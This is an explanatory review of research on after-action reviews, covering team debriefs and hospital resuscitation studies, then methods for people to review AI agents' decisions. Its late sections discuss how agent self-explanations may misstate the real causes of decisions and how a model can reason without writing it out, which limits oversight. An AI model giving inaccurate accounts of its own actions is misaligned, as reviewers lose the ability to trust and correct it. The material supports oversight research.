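Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost no difference between debriefs that used recordings or other electronic media and those that didn't. With outliers excluded, debriefs without media did slightly better, but there were only six such samples, with 145 participants or teams. Keiser and Arthur, by contrast, report that only two features, objective media and alignment, consistently made reviews more effective.

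Two experiments are consistent with the earlier result. In *The Comparative Effect of Subjective and Objective After-Action Reviews on Team Performance*, Villado and Arthur (2013) compared teams that reviewed a recording, teams that relied on memory and teams that held no review. Teams that held either kind of review performed better than teams that held none, and had more confidence, cohesion and open communication. Neither kind improved members' knowledge of the task. The difference between recording and memory was not significant on any of the five outcomes.

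*The Comparative Effectiveness of After-Action Reviews in Co-located and Distributed Team Training* (Jarrett, 2012) also compared debriefs with and without video, in an experiment with 123 four-person teams that Jarrett and colleagues later published. Students operated simulated tanks over three sessions. Between missions, some teams watched video of their performance, some discussed it from memory and some did neither. Teammates shared a room in half of the conditions and were kept apart in the other half. The video made no significant difference to any outcome in either setting.

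If Jarrett divided the teams evenly, about 41 watched video and 41 relied on memory. The standard error of the difference would then be roughly 0.22 standard deviations, so the experiment could have failed to detect a benefit of 0.3. The result still makes a large benefit from video unlikely, at least for students discussing a mission they have just finished.

Winfred Arthur worked on both experiments and the 2021 meta-analysis, so a dispute between rival research groups doesn't explain the different results. The results may differ because the meta-analysis covered a wider range of outcomes, though both experiments also measured attitudes and knowledge and found no advantage for recordings. Studies with recordings may also differ from the rest in some other way. The effect may depend on who leads the review, since Keiser and Arthur found recordings especially useful in self-led reviews.

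Keiser (2024), in *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)*, examined 91 studies of 113 reviews. In 92 percent, people used technology to perform the task, for example in a simulator, but they used it to give feedback in only 52 percent. Keiser found little guidance on how to use technology well. Teams can use it poorly, for example by playing back an entire mission when they could spend the time on two important decisions. An average over all studies with video combines good uses with poor ones.

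On this evidence, a recording is unlikely to improve performance much when the team has just finished a task and remembers it well. There is more reason to use one when nobody saw the whole event or there is no expert to lead the review, and recordings are still useful for checking memory.

A film can also replace a person's own review. In the filmed-review experiment, Ellis and colleagues had students run a simulated brewery for 15 minutes and try to capture as much of the beer market as they could. They then randomly assigned the students to spend about ten minutes reviewing their own moves with the experimenter, watching a film of him reviewing another player's moves, or taking a break. Afterwards the students played again, starting in a different city.

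| Between the two games | People | Market share, first game | Market share, second game | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed their own game | 36 | 2.16% | 5.79% | 3.63 |
| Watched a film of another player's review | 38 | 2.12% | 4.98% | 2.86 |
| Took a break | 38 | 1.54% | 3.19% | 1.65 |

People who took a break doubled their share, which shows how much practice alone can improve performance. The two review groups together improved significantly more than the break group, and the difference between them was not significant. But the film produced about three-fifths of the extra gain from a personal review, and when Ellis and colleagues compared each review group separately with the break group, only the personal review had a significant effect. They say it is inconclusive whether the two methods work similarly well. They had also picked the best film from several,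 so an ordinary one might do worse.

Even if a film is less effective, an organization can show it to any number of people who do the same job. But it would not help the emergency team much, because their problem came from what three particular people had assumed about one another.

### How long to spend

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found no relationship between the length of a debrief and its effect. However, they had the length for only 17 samples, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. They could therefore have missed a moderate benefit from longer debriefs. Longer debriefs may also follow events that went badly or were hard to understand, which would make the extra time look less useful than it was.

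The later finding could explain the weak correlation. If longer reviews help individuals but do little for teams, or even tire them, the two patterns could cancel out when researchers combine results for individuals and teams. But as QIC-WD reports it, the finding compares individuals with teams in reviews of more than 20 minutes, so it doesn't show that an individual gains more from 30 minutes than from 15.

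The result is still surprising, because five people who share 20 minutes have an average of four minutes each to talk, so one might expect teams to need more time. Perhaps an expert can keep finding new things to work on with one person, while a team that has run out of new information goes back over what everyone knows. No experiment described here varied length alone, so a fixed limit of 20 minutes has no good basis. The debriefs in the 2013 meta-analysis averaged 18 minutes, so three-minute hospital huddles and the Army's two-hour battalion reviews are also largely untested.

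### Whether people feel safe to speak

A good recording and good questions won't help much if people hide what they were thinking. Psychological safety is people's sense that they can admit a mistake, ask a question or disagree without suffering for it. Ellis and colleagues argue that people who feel secure discussing their errors are more willing to learn from them. They thought the film helped in this way because no instructor was judging the viewers, so they had less reason to blame the game for their losses.

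Ellis and colleagues did not measure psychological safety, and they found that the film did no better than the personal review. But the personal review helped mainly students who had been confident of doing well before the first game, while the benefit of the film did not depend on confidence. They think this is because people in a personal review have to rely on their own judgment to work out what went wrong. Whatever the reason, a facilitator may need to give an unsure trainee more help than a confident one.

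In *Team learning*, Hebles, Rossel and Yániz studied how facilitators make people feel safe in debriefs, using 23 work teams (112 members) from a range of industries in Chile. In the better debriefs, facilitators stated the purpose and the main performance problem, followed the phases of the discussion and made sure everyone took part. They also balanced questions with persuasion, which Hebles and colleagues link to both psychological safety and the team's commitment to what it had agreed. Small teams whose members had different jobs and depended on one another had better debriefs.

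Hebles and colleagues judged the debrief conversations by scoring the quality of each debrief and counting contributions. They did not test whether the teams' work improved. Their finding about participation is also partly circular, because a facilitator who gets everyone to speak will raise the count.

Debriefing with good judgment balances questions with persuasion. The instructor states a concern before asking about it, a technique trainers call advocacy-inquiry. *Helping healthcare teams to debrief effectively* analyzed video of 50 debriefs and found that participants reflected more in response to advocacy-inquiry. This gives the method some support, but facilitators chose when to use it and may have saved it for moments when people were ready to think aloud.

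Psychological safety may be a result of debriefing as well as a condition for it. In Villado and Arthur's experiment, teams that held reviews communicated more openly than teams that did not. Because the teams were assigned at random, they were less likely to differ in openness beforehand than teams that chose whether to hold reviews. A team whose members are guarded in their first debrief may therefore have reason to hold another.

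## Do the gains appear in real work, and do they last?

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's meta-analysis includes 40 samples from simulations, with an average effect of 0.70, and only six from real settings, with an average of 0.56. But all three outliers were simulations, and without them the simulation average falls to 0.53. Debriefs therefore look about as effective in real settings as in simulations.

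The figure for real settings comes from only 348 people or teams. The variation among the six results suggests a standard error of about 0.11, so the true average could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.8. Real work is also a harder test. An instructor can build a simulated emergency around one skill, debrief the team and run a similar emergency the same afternoon. On a hospital ward, the next emergency may come weeks later with different colleagues, and the patient may die even if the team performs well.

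### Better technique, but not clearly more survivors

Cardiac arrests are a good test of whether debriefs improve real work, because researchers can measure both the team's technique and the result. Some defibrillators record the depth and rate of chest compressions, and hospitals record whether the patient lived.

Keith Couper and colleagues published a meta-analysis of debriefing after critical illness in 2013. Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2022) report in *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* that 16 of the meta-analysis's 22 studies of technical performance favored debriefing. According to Gonzalez, the meta-analysis also found better short-term results for patients. The 22 studies include simulations, though, and a count of favorable studies doesn't show how large the benefit was.

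Edelson, Litzinger and colleagues (2008), in *Improving In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Process and Outcomes With Performance Debriefing*, studied doctors in training at a university hospital. For about a year, the doctors met weekly to review the previous week's resuscitations using the defibrillator records. Their cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) improved and more patients survived at first, but the number who lived to leave the hospital did not increase.

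*Interdisciplinary ICU Cardiac Arrest Debriefing Improves Survival Outcomes* (Wolfe, Zebuhr and colleagues, 2014) describes a broader program in the intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Within three weeks of a cardiac arrest, a doctor presented the child's history, the recorded data and the outcome for discussion. Anyone who worked in the unit could come, and about 25 people usually did, though a resuscitation team there has only seven to ten members. Wolfe and colleagues compared the 18 months before the program with an 18-month period after its six-month introduction.

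| | Before the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| 30-second periods of CPR that met all four quality targets (patients aged 8 or older) | 29% | 61% |
| Arrests after which circulation returned for at least 20 minutes | 72% | 81% |
| Children who survived to leave the hospital | 33% | 52% |
| Children who survived with a good neurological outcome | 29% | 50% |

The clearest result is the improvement in technique, measured against targets for the depth and rate of compressions, interruptions, and leaning on the chest between compressions. The gain remained after Wolfe and colleagues adjusted for long resuscitations contributing many 30-second periods each.

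The survival results are much less certain. Only the difference in good neurological outcomes was statistically significant. Before the program, 15 of 52 children had good outcomes, compared with 21 of 42 with it. If one fewer child had done well in the later period, the simple comparison would no longer have been significant.

A before-and-after study also can't show what would have happened without the program. Care may have been improving anyway, and the two groups of children differed. In the earlier period, 54 percent were already receiving drugs to support their circulation when their hearts stopped, compared with 29 percent later. This suggests the earlier group was sicker, which would make the program look more effective than it was. But fewer children in the later group had heart rhythms that a shock can correct, which should have made survival less likely. Wolfe and colleagues adjusted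 for both differences, and the neurological result remained just significant, but they could not adjust for changes they had not measured.

The researchers also could not trace the extra survivors to better CPR, because the defibrillators recorded technique only for children aged 8 or older, and most of the patients were younger. Staff may also have performed better because they knew colleagues would review the recording. That would still be a benefit of the program, but it would not come from anything learned in the discussion.

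Robert Sutton, who had worked on the Philadelphia study, later helped run a more rigorous test, a randomized trial in 18 children's intensive care units. *Effect of Physiologic Point-of-Care Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Training on Survival* (Sutton and colleagues, 2022) compares usual care with a program of bedside CPR training and structured debriefing. Under usual care, 52.4 percent of the children survived with a good neurological outcome. The estimated benefit of the program was 3.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.6 points worse to 11.4 points better.

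The 21-point gain in Philadelphia is well outside that range. The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit, and it can't separate the effect of the debriefing from that of the training. The children under usual care also did about as well as the Philadelphia children had with their program, so there may have been less room to improve. Still, a randomized trial in 18 units is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison in one, and this trial gives hospitals little reason to expect debriefing to save many more children.

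Technique can matter even when a study finds no clear change in survival. Some patients have illnesses that no resuscitation can overcome, so survival changes less than technique does, and the change is harder to detect. Researchers would need nearly 1,600 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in survival from 50 to 55 percent. The Philadelphia unit had about 100 patients in three years.

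In other emergencies, the outcome depends more directly on what the team does. *Systematic review of clinical debriefing tools* (Phillips, Smith and colleagues, 2023) examined 21 forms and scripts for debriefing after real clinical events and found evidence of better patient outcomes for only one, which an Australian children's emergency department used after placing breathing tubes. The share of patients whose tube went in on the first attempt without a dangerous fall in oxygen or blood pressure rose from 48 to 78 percent. But the department introduced checklists and standard equipment at the same time, and either could explain much of the improvement.

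There is less evidence from ordinary workplaces. Of the 46 samples in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's meta-analysis, 28 were medical. Six came from real settings, which is too few to show how well debriefs work in a factory or an office.

### How long the benefit lasts

Few researchers have tested people months after a debrief. Muñoz and colleagues did so with 84 Chilean students who learned to escape from a burning office building in a computer game. Everyone played five games. After each of the last four, about half of the students discussed their performance in pairs for ten minutes with a facilitator, while the others read unrelated passages of literature. About 12 weeks later, all the students came back and played four more games, this time set in a burning hotel.

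| Average score | With reviews (44 students) | Without reviews (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Second game, before the first review | 1,104 | 967 |
| Fifth game, at the end of training | 1,407 | 1,293 |
| Sixth game, about 12 weeks later | 1,301 | 1,271 |
| Ninth game | 1,527 | 1,440 |

Over the 12 weeks, the students who had held reviews lost 106 points and the others lost 22. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 500, so chance could easily have produced that difference. The experiment provides no evidence that reviews keep people from losing a skill they don't practice.

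However, it is a poor test of whether the gains from reviews last, because the reviews produced no clear gains. Between the second game and the fifth, the students with reviews improved by 303 points and those without by 326. One possible reason is that everyone filled in a questionnaire after each of those games about whether they understood which actions had helped them and what they would do next. Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that this may have worked as a weak form of review.

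They also describe a 2009 experiment by Morgan and colleagues in which practicing anesthetists managed a simulated crisis and returned six to nine months later for another. Scores rose by 3.5 percent among those who had held a debrief and did not change among the rest. A debrief can therefore have an effect half a year later, though here it was small. The anesthetists who debriefed did so only once, and several debriefs might have helped more.

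Muñoz and colleagues suggest asking people to summarize the lessons at the end of each session and recall them during the months without practice, but they have not tested this addition. Recalling something helps people retain it, and a debrief doesn't necessarily require recall. A hospital can also keep holding debriefs, as the Philadelphia unit did, so that nobody has to rely on a discussion from six months ago. That unit's results reflect 18 months of repeated sessions, so they can't show how long the effect of any one session lasted.

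### Learning by the participants and by the organization

After the late injection, the lead physician, the resident and the nurse all know that someone has to take responsibility for the order. If none of them is working the following Saturday, another team can make the same mistake. The hospital as a whole learns only if something changes for people who were not in the room. For example, it could teach the new routine to the whole department or set the drug cabinet to release epinephrine without an order.

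The difference matters most where staff change often. Gonzalez describes a military hospital where deployments and transfers regularly took away nurses and unit leaders. The unit lost anything they had learned in a review unless somebody had already built it into the unit's training or procedures.

Opening the discussion to the whole unit, as in Philadelphia, is one way to spread a lesson. The planners of the 18-unit trial suggest in *Improving outcomes after pediatric cardiac arrest* that earlier programs may have failed to raise survival because only the people who had been at the event took part. The next patient's team might include none of them. This explanation is plausible, but the trial's result does not prove it.

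Debriefs can lead to changes that help staff who never hear about the discussion, such as a nurse who uses a repaired monitor on the next shift. Phillips and colleagues found that six of the 21 tools had led hospitals to change their equipment or procedures. Staff repaired faulty machines, revised checklists and replaced intravenous tubing that didn't fit.

An organization can also change its procedures for the worse. If the emergency team had wrongly decided that the drawer was jammed, the hospital might have replaced every drug cabinet without fixing the confusion about orders. A mistaken explanation does more damage once it becomes policy, so there is more reason to check it before changing procedures.

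### Why a good review may change nothing

Teams often hold no review. *The implementation of cardiac arrest treatment recommendations in English acute NHS trusts* found that only 40 of 73 surveyed hospital trusts provided debriefing after cardiac arrests, and those rarely used data on CPR quality. *Practice of debriefing of critical events*, a survey of Portuguese anesthesiologists, found that debriefing was absent or rare in more than half of the reported cases. The anesthesiologists agreed that debriefing should happen immediately after a critical event, but they had little time for it during their working day.

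Gonzalez tried to make reviews routine on a 40-bed ward of the military hospital. Nurses call a rapid response team when a patient is deteriorating. Staff had held reviews after fewer than 20 percent of these calls, though most staff had some training in the method. Gonzalez trained facilitators, provided an electronic form and had leaders remind staff at shift changes. Over 15 weeks, staff held reviews after 48.6 percent of eligible emergencies, so they still missed about half, even with someone actively promoting the reviews.

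Reports of safety problems during such emergencies fell by 75 percent over the same period. Gonzalez credits the reviews, but reports fell across all adult wards outside intensive care, and the project covered only one of them, where staff submitted 17 reviews. Rapid response nurses may have carried lessons to other wards. Staff may also have reported a smaller share of the problems that occurred.

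Even when a review takes place, its conclusions may not reach the people who can use them. Messer (2022), in *Improving AMC After Action Reports*, surveyed and interviewed eight people at the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command about its after-action reports, which are written documents, unlike after-action reviews, which are discussions. Five of the eight said poor access made the reports less useful. People did not know where to look or lacked permission to open the files, so they emailed whoever they thought might have a copy.

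Six of the eight complained that people who submitted reports never heard what happened as a result. Headquarters could take from six months to more than two years to deal with a lesson, by which time the staff involved had moved on to other work. One person had begun to question whether the reports were worth writing. This lack of feedback can make later reports worse, because people put less effort into a document they expect nobody to read.

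Messer, an Air Force major, had seen officers rush reports just to meet a requirement, and he chose participants who already knew the system. Eight interviews can't show how common these problems are across the command, but they do show that a storage system is not enough, because the US military already had a shared database for such reports and an Air Force rule required commands to upload them within 30 days of an event. Air Force rules also count a lesson as learned only once it has led to an improvement, so many entries in the command's tracking system were still only observations.

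Two of Messer's participants thought that the teams the command sends to open and run airfields used reports especially well. These teams often replace one another in the same place, so the new team needs to read the old team's findings immediately. A report on a large exercise may not be needed until the next exercise, which could be years later, and only parts of it concern any particular office.

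Even people who read a report may assume that fixing the problem is somebody else's job. All 21 tools that Phillips and colleagues examined help staff identify what should change, but only five describe how to make sure the change happens. Four assign each task to a named person in the debrief, and one sends the tasks to the department's head of quality improvement. The tools that Phillips and colleagues rated highest for emergency departments and intensive care have no such step.

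Naming someone to follow up seems sensible, though the evidence for it is thin. Of the six tools that led to changes in equipment or procedures, four had no formal process for following up. Motivated staff can evidently fix things without one, especially when the fix is as simple as ordering different tubing. A named person probably matters more when the change needs money or another department's agreement. For example, nobody in the emergency team can reprogram the drug cabinet, so they have to ask someone who can, and someone has to check whether it was done.

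The hospital should also check whether the lesson has reached the people who need it. Repeating the allergic emergency in a simulation with the original three would show only whether they remember the lesson, so the hospital should run the same simulation with a team that had no part in the debrief.

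## Does a structured review help people judge an AI agent's decisions?

People who review an AI agent's work usually have no memories of the event to compare, but two experiments suggest that a structured review can still help them. In one, people who worked through a set of questions found more faults in a game-playing agent. In the other, people who had a diagram of an agent's finished work were better at noticing that the agent had gone wrong. Both experiments measured how well people understood the agent, and neither tested whether the agent did better next time.

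### Questioning simulated pilots and soldiers

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a program that let people question a simulated fighter pilot after a mission. In the paper's example, the pilot spots an unknown aircraft, learns that it is hostile and shoots it down. The user reads a summary of the mission, selects the line "I started using my weapons" and asks why. Debrief lists the reasons, including that the pilot had met the rules of engagement, and adds that in slightly different circumstances the pilot might have flown closer instead. The user can then ask how the pilot knew that the rules allowed an attack.

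Debrief identified the reasons for the simulated pilot's decisions by experiment. During the mission, it stored the information the pilot had at each decision. Afterwards, it restored that information, disconnected the pilot's program from the simulator and ran the decision again. Then it removed one item at a time. If the program chose a different action without an item, that item was one of the reasons. The weapons decision took seven reruns. Debrief could test whether the simulated pilot would have fired without a confirmed identification, while a human pilot asked the same question about his own decision can only guess.

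The method could miss a reason that depended on something being absent. If the simulated pilot fired because no friendly aircraft was in the way, there might be no stored item to remove. Developers could fix this by recording the absence. Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve who tried Debrief found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behavior, but Johnson did not measure whether they judged its decisions more accurately.

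*Full Spectrum Command*, an Army training game, put trainees in charge of about 120 simulated soldiers in a city. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes the game's after-action review. The trainee replayed the mission, clicked on a soldier and chose from five questions about the mission, progress, organization, casualties and ammunition of that soldier's platoon. The game answered by filling in a prepared sentence from a log of thousands of events. *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) credits this work with coining the term "explainable artificial intelligence", now the name of a research field.

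The game's answers covered what a platoon was doing much better than why. It could report that the platoon would surround a building before attacking it, but not why, because the programmers had written in only the order of the steps. Core and colleagues give the example of a team that throws a grenade into a room before entering. If the program simply lists throwing the grenade as the step before entering, it has no record of why the team throws it.

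Questions can also expose mistakes even when the result is good. Core and colleagues imagine a simulated rifleman who never checks the rules of engagement. He looks competent whenever the rules allow him to fire, so an observer might watch many missions before catching the error, but a question about a single shot could reveal it. In *Full Spectrum Command*, the explanations revealed behavior that departed from Army doctrine, which was one reason van Lent and colleagues removed the questions about squads and smaller teams. When the Army evaluated the game in 2003, 60 percent of the soldiers said it had high training value, but the evaluation did not test the explanations.

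Debrief and *Full Spectrum Command* could answer questions because programmers had written the agents' knowledge as explicit rules and tasks, and the software recorded each agent's state while running. A neural network has no comparable list of rules. A language model can describe its reasons in fluent English, but the description may not match what caused the decision.

### The seven steps of AAR/AI

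*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues at Oregon State University (2021), adapts the Army's method for agents that use neural networks. The procedure is designed for people who know the agent's field of work but not how AI works. A facilitator takes one such person, the assessor, through a series of the agent's decisions so that the assessor can learn when to rely on the agent. The agent does not take part in the review.

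| Step | What the assessor and facilitator do |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | The facilitator explains the task and how the review works |
| 2. Explain the objectives | The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve |
| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | The assessor says what should happen next |
| 4. Identify what happened | The assessor watches the next part of the replay and describes it |
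| 5. Examine why | The assessor suggests a reason, notes anything good, bad or interesting, and then sees the agent's explanation |
| 6. Learn from the decision | The assessor says whether to let the agent make such decisions and what to change |
| 7. Learn from the whole review | The assessor sums up what went well and badly |

The assessor repeats steps 3 to 6 throughout the replay. Stating an expectation before watching each outcome also helps to guard against hindsight bias.

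The agent in these studies plays Tug of War, a game the researchers built with the StarCraft II engine. Two AI players fight along two lanes for up to 40 rounds. In each round, they choose which troops to buy and which lane to send them down, and a player wins by destroying either of the opponent's two bases. Before each purchase, the agent looks two rounds ahead. One neural network picks out promising purchases, a second predicts the battlefield that would follow each purchase and the opponent's reply, and a third estimates the chance of winning from there.

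The agent's predictions form a search tree, a branching diagram of possible futures. An assessor who knows the game can check whether a predicted battlefield is possible. Many other agents don't predict future states. They score each action and take the one with the highest score, so an assessor would see only a list of numbers.

In the first study, 11 students used the procedure with a paper version of the diagram. Only one said it had not helped, because he or she already understood the agent from playing similar games. Several of the others said the questions had kept their thinking organized. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the questions helped students judge the agent better.

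### A controlled test

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, included a control group, which the first study lacked. They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken an AI class. They randomly assigned 33 to use AAR/AI and 32 to work without it.

The researchers collected ten naturally occurring faults in the agent and exaggerated nine of them so that people could notice them. In one, the agent predicted that a damaged base would recover, which the rules don't allow. In another, buying two marines instead of one cut the predicted chance of winning from more than 99 percent to 0.1 percent.

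The researchers told everyone in a tutorial that the agent would lose. Participants then watched a replay that paused at two decisions. The search tree for each decision contained five of the faults. Both groups predicted the agent's move, watched what it did and looked for problems in the same diagram. The comparison group described the move, then marked and described problems in any order. The AAR/AI group also had to say why they thought the agent had made the move and what they would change, and answer similar questions about each problem they marked. They had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and they could label each problem.

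Participants could earn two points for each fault, one for marking the right place and one for describing it correctly. Reporting the same fault again earned nothing extra. Recall is the share of the 20 possible points that a person earned. Precision is the points a person earned divided by what they would have earned if every report had scored two.

| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
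|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23% | 8% |
| Precision | 18% | 12% |

All three differences are statistically significant, though the one in precision only barely. People who report more problems usually find more real ones but also raise more false alarms. The AAR/AI group had higher precision as well as higher recall, so it did not do better just by marking everything.

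In Khanna and colleagues' study, average recall was about three times as high with AAR/AI as without it, and the AAR/AI group did better on every one of the ten faults. They also report that people using AAR/AI were on average almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio of 5.9, which overstates the difference in likelihood. If 10 percent of people without AAR/AI find a fault, their odds of finding it are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 5.9 gives a success rate of about 40 percent, which is four times as high. The AAR/AI group still missed more than three-quarters of the available points, so an assessor who finishes the procedure should not assume that the agent has no other faults.

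The experiment can't show which part of the procedure helped. Both groups made predictions, so the benefit did not come from that step alone. It could have come from asking why, from working row by row or from the labels. People whose labels named a type of problem, such as "battlefield counting issues", tended to score higher, but they may have written better labels because they understood the agent better. The AAR/AI group also spent significantly more time on both decisions. A comparison group required to study the decisions for as long might have scored closer to the AAR/AI group.

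### Finding the decision worth reviewing

The participants also had help that someone reviewing a real agent would not have. The researchers had chosen two decisions that contained faults and trimmed the diagram to a small part of the search tree that included all the faults. In practice, a reviewer may face hundreds of decisions without knowing whether any are faulty.

Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, in *Why did my AI agent lose?*, add an opening stage in which the reviewer looks over the whole game. In their example, an imaginary user named Jane sees from a chart that one of the agent's bases began to lose health in round 13. She works back to round 11, when the opponent bought nine marines and the agent had expected one unit of another kind. The agent then put its next troops in the other lane. The example shows how someone might use the charts, but Tabatabai and colleagues did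 not test them with users.

The faults in the experiment were also wrong predictions rather than bad moves. An agent can predict something impossible and still buy the right troops, or lose because of a choice that no prediction in the diagram would explain. Finding a fault shows that part of the agent's reasoning is unreliable, but the reviewer still has to work out whether it made the agent lose.

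The method is harder to apply to agents built on language models because they don't normally produce a search tree. They leave a run record, which stores their observations, actions and any written reasoning in order. A reviewer can read it, but it may be very long, and it doesn't list the alternatives the agent could have chosen.

### Asking a language model about the record

Gu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory built the After-Action Explanation tool, which lets people ask a language model about an agent's behavior. A person and an agent first spend up to 15 minutes building a house together in the video game Minecraft. The person then watches two synchronized videos, one from each player's point of view, with a timeline that marks the agent's decisions.

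A chat window beside the videos connects to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. With each question, GPT-4 receives a log of events, a document about the mission and the agent, and the current time in the video, but not the video itself. If the agent kept chopping wood after its partner had collected enough for the whole house, the partner can ask which phase of its plan the agent was in and learn why it continued.

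How far the partner can trust GPT-4's answer depends on what is in the log. One agent follows a decision tree that programmers wrote, and its log records which branch was active, so GPT-4 can look up the cause much as *Full Spectrum Command* did. Another agent runs on a language model, and its log contains actions and chat messages but no branch, so GPT-4 may have to infer the reason, as an onlooker would. Gu and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which language models explained robots' behavior from logs. One had significant problems with accuracy, and the other's explanations were clear but not consistently accurate.

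Gu and colleagues had not tested whether the tool helps. They proposed an experiment in which people would build three houses, with or without the tool between rounds. The researchers could introduce errors into the agent's perception, decisions or actions, the same three categories that fighter pilots use, and see whether people could identify the cause.

### Reviewing a finished run as a diagram

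A more recent study, *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers agents that do office work. Its 20 participants used AI agents at least once a week, and each reviewed two or three completed tasks, such as screening job applicants or sorting news articles.

In every session, participants saw the original request, a checklist of the agent's progress and the final output in a chat window. In half of the sessions they could also open a workflow, a diagram with a box for each step and lines showing how information passed between steps. They could open a box to see the step's input and output, or run the step again. The researchers' program, Trace2Flow, used a language model to draw the workflow from the record of the agent's run.

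Every run contained an error. In the news task, the request mixed up two destinations, so the agent posted summaries of the irrelevant articles to the workplace messaging app Slack and put the relevant ones in a spreadsheet. In the hiring task, the agent accepted an applicant from a fictional place as someone living in Europe.

| | Chat only | Chat and workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's main steps that people recalled | 78% | 94% |
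| Agent's tools that people recalled | 66% | 84% |
| Correct answers about how the agent did the task | 57% | 82% |
| Correct judgments of whether the agent had completed the task | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Success in a similar task afterwards | 13 of 23 | 17 of 23 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the last. The workflow helped most when the error changed the shape of the diagram. Five of six people who had the workflow noticed the mixed-up news articles, compared with one of six who had only the chat. It helped much less with the fictional place, which three of six people caught with the workflow and two of six without it. The diagram correctly showed that the agent had checked where the applicant lived, but a person still had to read the application to see that the answer was wrong.

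People who checked only the final output judged the task correctly in one of ten sessions. One participant saw three applications in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet and assumed everything had worked. Those who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the request, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. People chose how to check, so part of this difference may exist because careful people both compare sources and notice more errors.

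Every run contained errors, so the correct judgment was always that the agent had not completed the task. A participant who distrusted everything would have had a perfect score. The workflow also improved people's knowledge of what the agent had done, so it probably didn't work only by making them suspicious. But the study can't show how often a workflow would lead people to reject good work. Wu and colleagues had also refined Trace2Flow on the tasks they used in the study. It might diagram other runs less accurately, and a reviewer who trusts a wrong diagram could be worse off than one without a diagram.

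The study tested a better record, without a facilitator or a fixed series of questions like those in AAR/AI. Video seems to add little to a human team's debrief, probably because the members remember the task. Someone who gives an agent a job and comes back when it has finished didn't see the work, so the form of the record may matter much more.

### Understanding the agent without changing it

The nurse and her colleagues could apply what they had learned from the late injection to the next patient. In AAR/AI, only the assessor learns, so the StarCraft agent would make the same impossible predictions in its next game, no matter how many of them people had found. At the end of her review, Jane suggests that engineers train the agent on more situations like the one it lost, but someone would still have to do that training and check the result.

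Understanding an agent better may be useful even if the agent stays the same. Khanna and colleagues give the example of a test pilot who has to decide when a human should overrule an AI system that flies a plane. But their experiment did not measure whether people who found more faults made better decisions about when to rely on the agent. Dodge and colleagues had asked their students whether they would let the agent decide for them, but had not tested whether the students' answers were right.

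Wu and colleagues came closest to measuring later performance. After each review, participants did a similar task, such as sorting articles on a new topic. Those with only the chat wrote a new request and could reuse the old one, while the others edited the workflow and ran it again. People with the workflow succeeded somewhat more often and took slightly longer (about six minutes, compared with five and a half), but chance could explain both differences. Any improvement had to come from the person's changes, so someone who had not noticed the mix-up in the news task could repeat it by reusing the old request or workflow.

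## Can an AI agent say afterwards why it acted?

An agent built on a language model will almost always answer if a reviewer asks why it did something. The answer can help the reviewer guess how the agent would behave in similar cases, but it may leave out or misstate what caused the decision. Researchers call such an answer a self-explanation, and call it faithful if it reports the actual cause.

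### Actions, written reasoning and later answers

In Wu and colleagues' hiring task, the agent accepted an applicant from a fictional place as someone living in Europe. Suppose a reviewer wants to know why. The log shows that the agent opened the application, checked the address and added a row to the spreadsheet. The agent may also have written reasoning just before adding the row, such as "address appears to be in Europe". If the reviewer asks the agent afterwards, it might answer that it judged the location by the spelling of the name.

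The software's automatic log, not the agent's own summary, is the best evidence of what the agent did. But a log of actions doesn't show why the agent took them. It would look the same whether the agent had guessed or had confused the place with a real town.

Reasoning that a model writes during the run is closer to the decision than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the model writes the reasoning first and then uses it to choose the action. It resembles the commentary of a trainee who thinks aloud in a simulator. But it can be incomplete. Transformer, an AI news site, reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, without writing out its reasoning. A model that can do this can presumably also accept an applicant without writing down why.

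When a reviewer asks an AI agent why it acted, the language model generates a new answer. It does this by repeatedly computing which word or word fragment should come next, given the record so far and the reviewer's question. Nothing in this process requires the model to retrieve the cause of its earlier decision, and it is likely to produce an answer that fits the record and sounds sensible, whether or not that answer is true.

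It also matters which model answers. When a reviewer gives the record to a different model, as Gu and colleagues did with GPT-4, that model is explaining a decision it didn't make. If the reviewer instead continues the original session, the model can still draw on internal values it computes from the earlier text, which may retain some information about the real reason.

In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have no access to the process that generates their outputs, so genuine introspection is unlikely. They also point out that asking for an explanation can change the decision. An agent told to justify every step may therefore behave differently than it would otherwise.

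### Do the explanations help predict what a model will do?

If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, a younger patient with the same symptoms might get a different diagnosis. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

Each model answered a yes-or-no question and explained its answer. One question, for example, was whether a patient with a certain age, blood pressure and type of chest pain had heart disease. A second model then predicted how the first would answer for another patient from the same data who differed in one or two features. It predicted once after seeing only the original question and answer, and again after also reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues did this for 7,000 pairs of cases covering health, employment, income,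 bank marketing and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predicting models.

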